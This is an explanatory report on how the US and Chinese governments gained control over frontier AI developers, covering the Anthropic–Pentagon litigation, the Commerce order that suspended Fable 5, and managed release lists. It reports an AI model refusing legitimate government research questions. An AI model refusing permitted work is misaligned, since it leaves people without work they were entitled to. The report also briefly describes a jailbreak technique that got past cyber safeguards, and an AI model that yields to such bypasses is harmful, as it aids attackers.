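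At the July 30 hearing, Lin tested how far the government's argument went by asking whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no, according to Parloff's (2026) live report, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*.

Anthropic didn't win on every claim. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, partly because the company had barely argued it, and she dismissed some claims against agencies that had taken no final action. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, still thought she had gone too far in Anthropic's favor. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he agreed that invoking "national security" can't end judicial review, but argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty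 an army faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Under Lin's ruling, though, the army can easily avoid that uncertainty by buying from another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In the Washington case, three judges refused on April 8 to suspend the FASCSA designation while they considered it, without deciding whether it was legal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints their order. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm that money couldn't later repair, but weighed this against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. The United States had been fighting Iran for weeks. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes their description of Anthropic's side of the balance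 as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm". The judges agreed to hear the case quickly.

At the May 19 argument, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao were more sympathetic to the Pentagon. On June 3 the department reaffirmed its decision, and Anthropic filed a second petition in case the first no longer covered it (Foretek 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

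On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1, with Katsas writing for himself and Rao, and Henderson dissenting. The majority held that FASCSA is broader than the statute in Lin's case, and did not say that she had misread that statute.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
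| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the majority; yes, according to Henderson |

The ruling depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word should be read in light of "sabotage" and "maliciously", which come before it. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", in a passage that Anthropic later quoted to the court. On this reading, Anthropic deliberately manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas wrote that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the court thought judges should resolve ambiguity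 in the government's favour where national security is at stake.

The two statutes use different words, and a supplier could "extract data" without malice, which helps the majority a little. But if "manipulate" covers any control over how a product works, it is hard to see what "sabotage" and "maliciously" add to the definition, or to name a software company that would fall outside it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) points out that a company that can cut off customers who don't pay could "deny" the government a service. A company that sends out updates could also "manipulate" its own product.

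Henderson similarly objected that the phrase "or otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, like those listed before it. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor that enforces a lawful restriction in good faith must give in to the secretary or risk "being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from hostile foreigners. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* contrasts her view with the reaction of Emil Michael, who wrote that "the hammer of justice" had smashed Anthropic's arguments.

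The majority said that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its fears. It relied on three things:

- **Training:** by its own account, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop the model from doing certain tasks.
- **Refusals:** Claude had refused to answer questions from government researchers.
- **The overseas operation:** the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in it.

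From these the majority concluded that a "critical defense system" that relied on Claude might "fail to engage" when the Pentagon needed it.

Lin had considered the same incidents and gave them much less weight. The researchers worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the public health agency, and were using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic fixed the problem promptly, and nothing in the record suggested that the agency was unhappy with the result. In the overseas operation, she saw only one comment from an executive and no attempt to stop anything. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) also notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after installation. The majority thought it was enough that the company trains the model.

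The CDC episode is weak evidence about military systems, but it shows that a model can refuse a legitimate government task because of how its developer trained it. The Pentagon's tests would catch many such refusals before installation, though probably not every one that might occur in a war. The main weakness of the argument is that it applies to every developer, since they all train their models to refuse some things. Anthropic differed from the others because it had written down two limits and wouldn't remove them.

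The majority also accepted Hegseth's finding that no less drastic measure would work. It reasoned that checking Claude's uses system by system would have been slow, costly and uncertain, so he could choose to end its use entirely. Anthropic argued that he could have cancelled its contracts without labeling it a threat. The judges replied that cancelling them for the same stated reasons would have been just as embarrassing, and noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. That figure is poor evidence of the label's effect on a company, because Lin's injunction had blocked the broader measures for most of that time.

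The Pentagon had not given Anthropic the advance notice that FASCSA normally requires. The majority held that urgency allowed the department to act first, and that the department had promptly given Anthropic its reasons and a chance to reply. The majority also called the lack of notice harmless because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. On that reasoning, a company has the least protection against an official who decided before looking at the evidence. Lin had refused to assume that a hearing would not have changed his mind. She cited a D.C. Circuit decision, issued nine days before hers, that required notice before the Pentagon could list the Chinese company Hesai as a military company.

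### Did the government punish speech?

The courts also disagreed about free speech, which the difference in wording cannot explain. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion had hurt the company, but found "no causal connection" between the two. The Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's views on AI safety for years and kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits. In the majority's view, the Pentagon removed Claude because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential.

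The rulings can be partly reconciled. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the FASCSA exclusion. Lin reviewed the Section 3252 designation along with the two openly hostile social media posts and a ban on all business with military contractors, which went far beyond removing one product. But Lin held that the designation was also retaliation, and Hegseth signed it on the same day as the FASCSA exclusion, after the same dispute.

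The timing supports both courts. Hegseth tied his February 24 threat of designation only to the contract term, and Amodei did not publicly refuse until two days later, which favours the majority. But newspapers had been covering the dispute since January, Amodei had already published a long essay and given an interview about it, and Michael expressly held Anthropic's behaviour in the press against the company in his memo. The refusal was probably the main reason for cutting Anthropic off. It is much less clear that the government would have treated a company that refused quietly the same way, and Michael's memo is difficult to reconcile with a finding that Anthropic's public statements had no connection to its treatment.

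### Where the dispute stands

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, excused the lack of notice, contradicted the court's own due process decisions and ignored the evidence of retaliation. Supporters of the request included former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). On November 18 the government urged the full court to refuse, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Full courts rarely grant such requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most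 because of the dissent and the conflict with California.

Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon work under one statute, while Lin's permanent injunction protects it from the broader measures. The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military data software. It isn't clear how that statement applied to the NSA, which belongs to the department and was still testing Mythos in August. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the federal government as a whole, so agencies outside the Pentagon may use Claude.

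The exclusion is also much narrower than what Hegseth announced in February. According to Mondaq (2026), contractors have to remove Claude only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, and only from work on the contract in question. A company that builds aircraft for the Air Force can generally keep using Claude for unrelated commercial work, and the government can grant waivers even for covered work. Steptoe found that, as of mid-October, the Pentagon hadn't posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting database, which it must do before the ban applies broadly. Even so, some contractors may remove Claude everywhere because they can't easily prove that they keep it out of covered work.

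### Can the government compel a developer?

Neither court had to decide whether the government can force a developer to supply a model without restrictions. Hegseth mentioned the DPA in February but never used it, so no judge has said what it allows. The government came closest to compulsion in the social media posts, where Hegseth declared that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Anthropic had already offered to help with the transition, so nobody found out whether these orders had legal force.

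The cases settled some narrower points, at least for now. Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and drop one whose terms it dislikes. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. That concession matters most for Anthropic's computing power, which Pentagon contractors supply. Unless the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court intervenes, the Pentagon can use FASCSA to exclude a company for limits that the company states openly and applies in good faith.

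Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for what it said about its product. She did not decide whether training a model is a form of speech, and she expressly left aside Anthropic's wider arguments about discrimination against its views.

If the government tries a DPA order, the two sides may dispute whether an unrestricted Claude would be a new product, and each could cite the case it lost. The government could cite Lin, who described the two limits on Pentagon use as purely contractual, which suggests that the order would require the same model with a clause removed. Anthropic could cite the D.C. Circuit majority, which wrote that the company enforces its restrictions through training, to argue that the Pentagon wants a model nobody has built.

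## How did Washington gain a say over who gets new models?

While the courts considered whether the Pentagon could drop Anthropic, other parts of the government were gaining influence over who gets a new model, and when. Until 2026 developers had decided this themselves. In June an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer worldwide. Two weeks later OpenAI let officials approve the first customers for its new model. All this happened without a change in any company's ownership or a new law from Congress. The administration says developers cooperate voluntarily, which is true of some of these steps but plainly untrue of at least one.

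### The executive order of June 2

The process began in April, when Anthropic announced that Mythos was unusually good at hacking and the White House asked the company not to give the model to more customers. In May, Kevin Hassett, who heads the president's National Economic Council, said officials were studying a security review before release. He compared it to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

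The order President Trump signed on June 2 was milder. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told the NSA and other agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and set a threshold. The NSA's director would decide which models were above it and therefore counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask for a decision on a model it was still building, give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

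The 30-day review comes before a model's release to trusted partners, not before its public release, though press accounts, including *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026), tend to describe it as a review 30 days before release. Officials see the model first, then selected partners, then everyone else. The order sets no limit on the partner stage, which is where officials gain a say over particular customers. They had a respectable reason to want that say, since the order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better cyber defences, and a developer left to itself might serve its largest customers first.

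Trump cited no particular statute, only his general authority as president. The scheme had to be voluntary because, as Just Security points out, he could not lawfully have made it mandatory without a statute and the courts would quickly have stopped him if he had tried.

Section 3(c) of the order also states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing of new models. An agency can still impose a licensing requirement under another law, and the Commerce Department did so ten days later.

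### Why did Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to provide Fable 5, its new public model, or Mythos 5, its more tightly restricted counterpart, to any foreign person. The rule applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* cites sources who said the company had 90 minutes to do it. Fable 5 stayed off for 18 days.

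Officials, Anthropic and the press have explained the order differently, but their explanations are mostly compatible. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter concerned foreign users and gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to bypass the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks.

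The warning reportedly came from Amazon. According to Rasser, Amazon's security researchers found the jailbreak, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Axios explains that Bessent was a natural person to call because large American banks planned to use Mythos. Amazon has conflicting interests as a source, since it has invested heavily in Anthropic and rents it computing power but also develops its own models.

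Amazon's warning prompted the order, which responded to the jailbreak but took the legal form of a restriction on foreign access. That is a poor way to deal with a jailbreak. Rozenshtein (2026) observes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a Russian criminal can, and that a ban on foreign staff could keep away some of the researchers needed to fix it. Officials probably chose export controls because they could impose them the same day.

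The main disagreement is over how serious the problem was and whether Anthropic refused to deal with it. Rozenshtein summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown that Fable 5 could help someone operate a cyberweapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort, when the company would do neither.

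Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any jailbreak. The company said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. It added that no developer can yet block every narrow jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

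Neither side has published enough to settle this. Anthropic's point about GPT-5.5 is a good answer if the technique could do no more than the demonstration, but outsiders can't check whether that's true. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic also didn't mention the request to fix or withdraw the model, which Sacks said it had refused. Sacks gave no public evidence for the cyberweapon. Nobody outside the dispute is known to have tested the claim before the government acted on it, which is Rasser's main complaint. He objects that one company's private report to a cabinet secretary decided the matter, though he doesn't assume that Anthropic was right.

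Some people suspected the order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth welcomed it and said it vindicated his decision to remove Anthropic from his department, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models from other companies. But two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to hold back a model of similar ability, so officials were evidently worried about more than one company. Still, OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's.

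### The legal basis and the lawsuit

Export law suits a hosted model poorly, and this letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, made the problem worse. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce relied on. The first is a regulation about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to cut off foreign nationals from every country, and didn't explain what the military-intelligence use was. The second provision fits more closely, because it allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

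Neither provision settles whether someone who sends a question to a model and reads the answer has received an export. Commerce could argue that answers leak the technology, because a rival can train its own model on them. But Commerce's own rules don't count handing a finished program to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though a determined engineer can often work backwards from the program to something like its source code. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that the existing law didn't clearly cover it.

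On June 23 an Anthropic customer called Legion LegalTech sued the government in federal court in Washington. It argued that no statute gave Commerce this power, that a decision so important needed clear authorization from Congress, and that a model's answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some emergency controls. It also said that losing Fable 5 was endangering its business. A week later the government lifted the controls, so the court may never need to decide whether they were legal.

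This favors the government, because an order with a doubtful legal basis can still work if it does the company enough harm in the first week. A court might well have found this order unlawful, but a lawsuit takes months, and Anthropic lost its best products within hours.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Access came back in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to "certain trusted partners" listed in an annex to his letter, and to foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter and describes the partners as major US firms and government agencies. On June 30 Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

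The final letter, which Reuters saw, linked this to promises from Anthropic. DW reports that the company agreed to look for and deal with security risks before anyone else raised them, and to cooperate with the government on a protocol. Anthropic also worked closely with officials to train a new classifier, a separate program that screens requests before Fable 5 answers them. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. In its redeployment post, Anthropic (2026) still maintained that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work.

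With the classifier, officials went beyond the question of who could use the model and helped decide what the public version would refuse to do. The change was small and perhaps sensible, but it probably blocked some harmless answers. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* warned of false positives. The same article quotes Lutnick's announcement that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

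Anthropic did not object in principle to the government being able to stop a release. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that on June 10 Amodei called for mandatory tests by a qualified third party, covering hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed, under a law with protections against favouritism. Two days later the government blocked a model with no such law in place.

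### Customer by customer

On June 26, OpenAI announced three new models, the most capable being GPT-5.6 Sol. It had planned to release them to everyone that day, but the White House asked it to start with a small group because both thought Sol was about as capable as Mythos. The Next Web (2026) reported that the group had roughly 20 partners and called this the first American release of a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

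OpenAI described the government's role more mildly in public than in private. Its announcement referred to trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean merely that OpenAI had sent officials a list. But in a memo to staff the day before, obtained by The Information and quoted by Gold, Sam Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The memo is probably more accurate, since Altman had to explain to employees why they couldn't ship the product, while in public OpenAI had to avoid annoying the White House.

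The request had no stated legal basis. The executive order provided for choosing partners together, but agencies had until August 1 to design that process and hadn't finished. AI companies weren't sure which part of the government was in charge, because the Commerce Department had dealt with Anthropic and the White House was dealing with OpenAI. At least 100 executives, security experts and academics wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director with concerns about the administration's actions, according to The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026).

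OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, defenders of computer networks and partners abroad. It also called the preview the surest way to a wide release within weeks, which proved correct. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI had waited about 12 days, while Anthropic had lost 18 days of a product already in use. A company that compares the two cases will probably agree to the next request.

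### Who chooses the first customers?

Anthropic and OpenAI had both restricted their best hacking models before the government asked. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. They wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers could get the same tools. Until the summer, the companies chose the programmes' members themselves.

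On July 17 CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that this had changed. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was deciding which companies and organisations could have the newest models. That week the White House had also launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order called for. According to Income Magazine's Romanian summary of the report, *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*, one of CNBC's sources said the new mechanism would make the White House a coordinating centre that decides who may test or use the most advanced models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) went further, saying that the Glasswing and Daybreak lists now required government approval.

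A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the administration doesn't approve releases by private companies, that testing is voluntary, and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models.

CNBC's sources and the official were all anonymous, but there is firmer evidence that the government had approved customers before. An annex to Lutnick's June 26 letter named who could have Mythos 5, and a day earlier Altman's memo had described the same practice at OpenAI. It is unclear whether officials were still approving customers in July or only giving advice. If they were still approving them, they had little written authority to do so. Under the June order, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and has no role in choosing customers. The order lets a developer choose partners together with officials but doesn't require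 it.

On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, which it said came close to Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks, who had defended the Fable order a month earlier, called this worrying and warned that the United States could lose its lead if it slowed innovation. Washington's control over who gets American models matters less if customers can get nearly equivalent ones from China.

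### The framework nobody can read

In early August the administration finished the voluntary framework for testing frontier models, the last task in the June order, but did not publish it. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, according to the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

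Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had already argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework was "voluntary" in name only. No single step amounts to licensing, he wrote, but together they let the president set the standard for a model, choose who gets it early and decide when the public may have it. A writer for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, said much the same in *What Should Be Done* (2026), more than a month before the framework existed.

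Licensing normally means that a company needs permission, that it can be punished for going ahead without it, and that it can find out what it must do to qualify. The Fable order met the first two conditions, and was literally a licence requirement. The GPT-5.6 preview met the first in practice. For the August framework, outsiders can't tell. Conner's Lawfare article lists basic facts that were still unknown, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to see it and whether a developer that takes part may share a model with foreign governments. (Britain's AISI published tests of OpenAI's newest model in November, so if there is a ban on sharing, it probably isn't total.)

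The administration may have good reasons to hide parts of the procedure. Foreign hackers could learn from a published threshold what American agencies consider dangerous, and a developer could tune its model to score just below it. But the June order made only the tests classified, not the procedure.

The secrecy also favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that big developers had read the framework, but open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Stan also reports that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted it published. Developers of open models have the most to lose from not knowing the rules, because they can't take back released weights if they learn too late that the rules applied.

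Conner gives examples of possible abuse, which he says are hypothetical. A president could give his own party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other party. Or he could delay one company's model while letting a competitor in which his family has invested go ahead. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but voters might not find out if it did, because the lists and the rules are both secret.

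Another limit of control over releases, whoever exercises it, is that it doesn't cover models a developer keeps for itself. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre at Georgetown University, told Axios that unreleased models can also leak or be misused inside the company. She proposes assessing each company's most capable models every few months, whether or not the company plans to sell them.

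### Shares, an accord and a task force

The government acquired this influence without owning shares, though people debated for much of the year whether it should. The proposals ranged from Senator Sanders' 50% tax in stock to the 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly discussed. A small non-voting stake would have given officials less control over GPT-5.6 than their request in June did. A stake might also weaken the government's position as a regulator, because if it owned part of OpenAI and then delayed an Anthropic model, it would appear to be protecting its investment.

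On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to watch over them. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It gives the government little direct control because the auditors work with the companies, although Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord.

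On October 4, the president chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported. A president can't create new legal powers by forming a task force, so it has to use those its members' agencies already hold, which together are extensive. Emil Michael, one of the members, told The Information that he would use export controls, among other tools, against uncooperative companies.

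This use of export controls differs from the one in June, when officials at least pointed to a particular jailbreak. Michael was describing a penalty for a company's attitude. A developer could argue, as Anthropic did before Judge Lin, that the government was punishing it for speaking up, but it would first have to survive losing its customers.

### How voluntary is the cooperation?

The table below places each step on The Cairo Review's ladder, whose rungs are, from lowest to highest, visibility, conditional permission, operational integration and ownership. It also shows what a company risked by refusing.

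| Step | Risk of refusing | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | None under the order | Visibility, with an optional start on conditional permission |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive | Fines and prosecution under export law | Conditional permission, by order |
| New Fable 5 classifier | Possibly a longer shutdown | A small step into operational integration |
| GPT-5.6 preview | No stated penalty, but Anthropic's models were still restricted | Conditional permission, by request |
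| Early-access lists in July | Unclear | Conditional permission, if CNBC's sources are right |
| August framework | Unknown to the public | At least visibility |
| Equity proposals | Depends on the proposal | Part-ownership, with or without votes |
| September accord | No legal penalty | Visibility, mainly for auditors |
| Super Intelligence Force | Export controls, if Michael gets his way | No rung of its own |

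The administration is right that, apart from the June directive, it has not shown that developers have a legal duty to comply. Developers also had their own reasons to cooperate, and a good part of what happened was voluntary. They had restricted their hacking models before anyone asked, and Anthropic wanted the government to have a lawful power to block releases.

The claim that the government doesn't approve releases is hard to accept after Lutnick announced that it had approved one. OpenAI's consent is also hard to see as a free choice. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw a model used by hundreds of millions of people, so officials didn't need to threaten OpenAI. Michael's statement in October made the threat explicit, and every company that has cooperated since then knows what may happen if it stops.

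Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy" as early as June, because the White House publicly opposed regulation while shaping the industry case by case. This approach suits officials, who can act quickly and needn't defend a general rule. It could also suit a favoured company, but anyone else has no rule to rely on and no written decision to challenge.

The midterm elections have not yet changed any of this. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and their committees can then demand the framework and the access lists, and question Lutnick and Michael under oath. Several senators had already written to the administration about the framework, and Conner wanted the next Congress to make hearings a priority if this one refused to hold them. Hearings could end much of the secrecy, but a law to end the controls would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority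 in both chambers.

It isn't clear that most Democrats would want to end them. Conner himself thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and would let a president restrict a dangerous model for a limited time if the government disclosed its decision and the courts could review it. A new Congress that followed his advice would give Washington stronger legal authority over releases than it has now, but would make its use less arbitrary.

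## How do China and other governments control their developers?

The US government gained its influence over new models within a few months, mostly by using laws written for other purposes. The Chinese government was directing private technology companies long before frontier models existed. The European Union passed a law covering AI models in 2024 but delayed enforcement of that part until August 2026. Most other governments have no leading developer to control, and depend on what the US and Chinese governments allow their developers to supply.

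### What can Beijing demand of a developer?

Foreign critics most often point to the duty to help Chinese intelligence. Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) obliges every organisation and citizen to support state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require that help. Officers with the right papers may enter restricted premises, question people, and examine or take files and materials. They may also requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, but must return them and pay for their use. Anyone who obstructs the officers risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime.

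A copy of a model's weights could plausibly count as "materials", though the list of things officers may requisition doesn't mention software. The duty covers only intelligence work, so it wouldn't obviously let a ministry order a developer to write drone software. But Article 2 counts economic and social development among the interests that intelligence work protects, so this limit is very loose. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) called the new obligations ill-defined and open-ended. The law forbids agencies to exceed their powers and lets people complain if they do, but it also requires everyone to keep secret what they know of intelligence work, so outsiders would probably never hear of a demand for weights.

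Registration gives civilian regulators more routine control. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the company labelled it. The rules don't apply to models never offered to the Chinese public, so they have the same gap as American controls over releases.

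The state also buys shares in developers. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that powerful state-backed institutions joined DeepSeek's funding round of nearly $16 billion in October 2026. In November, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* found two state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, in the registry records of the partnership that holds the new investors' money. State investors don't necessarily control the company. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, led its first outside funding round himself in June and kept control. A tiny stake can give the state more influence than a large one if it comes with a board seat. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's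 main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director.

Beijing also influences which chips developers can get. According to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, President Trump has said that Beijing broadly refuses to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because it wants them to develop their own. Chinese chipmakers now have 41% of the home market for AI accelerators, though American export controls probably explain much of that. The Cairo Review reports that officials are pressing state-owned companies to build more computing capacity, and that the current five-year plan provides for a national system to monitor and dispatch it. A developer that is short of chips and rents computing capacity from a state data centre has a strong reason to cooperate with the government without being told to.

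China's newest controls restrict foreign travel by people who work on AI. In March 2025 Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States (The Decoder, *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*). Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that by May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval for any trip abroad (The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). Officials chose them for the importance of their work, regardless of rank. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned firms, but not usually by private employees.

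In September the authorities began requiring the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives to get the same approval, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). New rules that took effect that month also allow exit bans on people who endanger "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist, told AFP in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily. These controls can stop a researcher from taking a job in California, though they still can't make one work hard. The Defense Production Act gives an American president no comparable power, because it excludes employment contracts.

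### How Beijing undid Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that can write an app or research a market with little supervision. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore but kept engineers in Beijing and Wuhan, according to Thubron, in *China blocks Meta's $2 billion Manus deal over national security concerns*. Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

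Beijing opened an investigation in January. In March the Financial Times reported that two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, could not leave China during the investigation. On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement and told the parties to withdraw. It gave no detailed reasons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China blocks Meta's AI startup deal* (2026).

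By the time China blocked Meta's acquisition of Manus, Meta had already moved Manus into its internal systems and taken on its executives (Liu, 2026, *China blocks Meta's acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus*). Meta maintained that the deal was legal, but on August 11 Manus announced that it was becoming independent again and warned that some users might lose their data (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

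Beijing managed this even though the seller was in Singapore and the buyer in the United States. It could still reach the founders and whatever Manus still had in China, and Meta had reason to avoid a fight because it sells a lot of advertising to Chinese exporters. Beijing stopped an American company from having Manus without taking it for itself, much as Washington's export controls stop Chinese companies from having chips. Beijing was also trying to prevent similar deals. Thubron notes reports that officials had told ByteDance, Moonshot AI and StepFun not to accept American investment without approval.

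### Does Beijing need to seize anything?

The Cairo Review argues that China would gain little by nationalizing its AI developers, because it can already direct them through permits, chips, contracts and Party channels, and if it owned them it would also have to run them. It therefore calls the assumption by some people in Washington that China could nationalize them overnight "partly true and mostly misleading". It sees China as further from formal nationalization than many Americans think, but closer than the United States to a system in which private developers do what the state wants.

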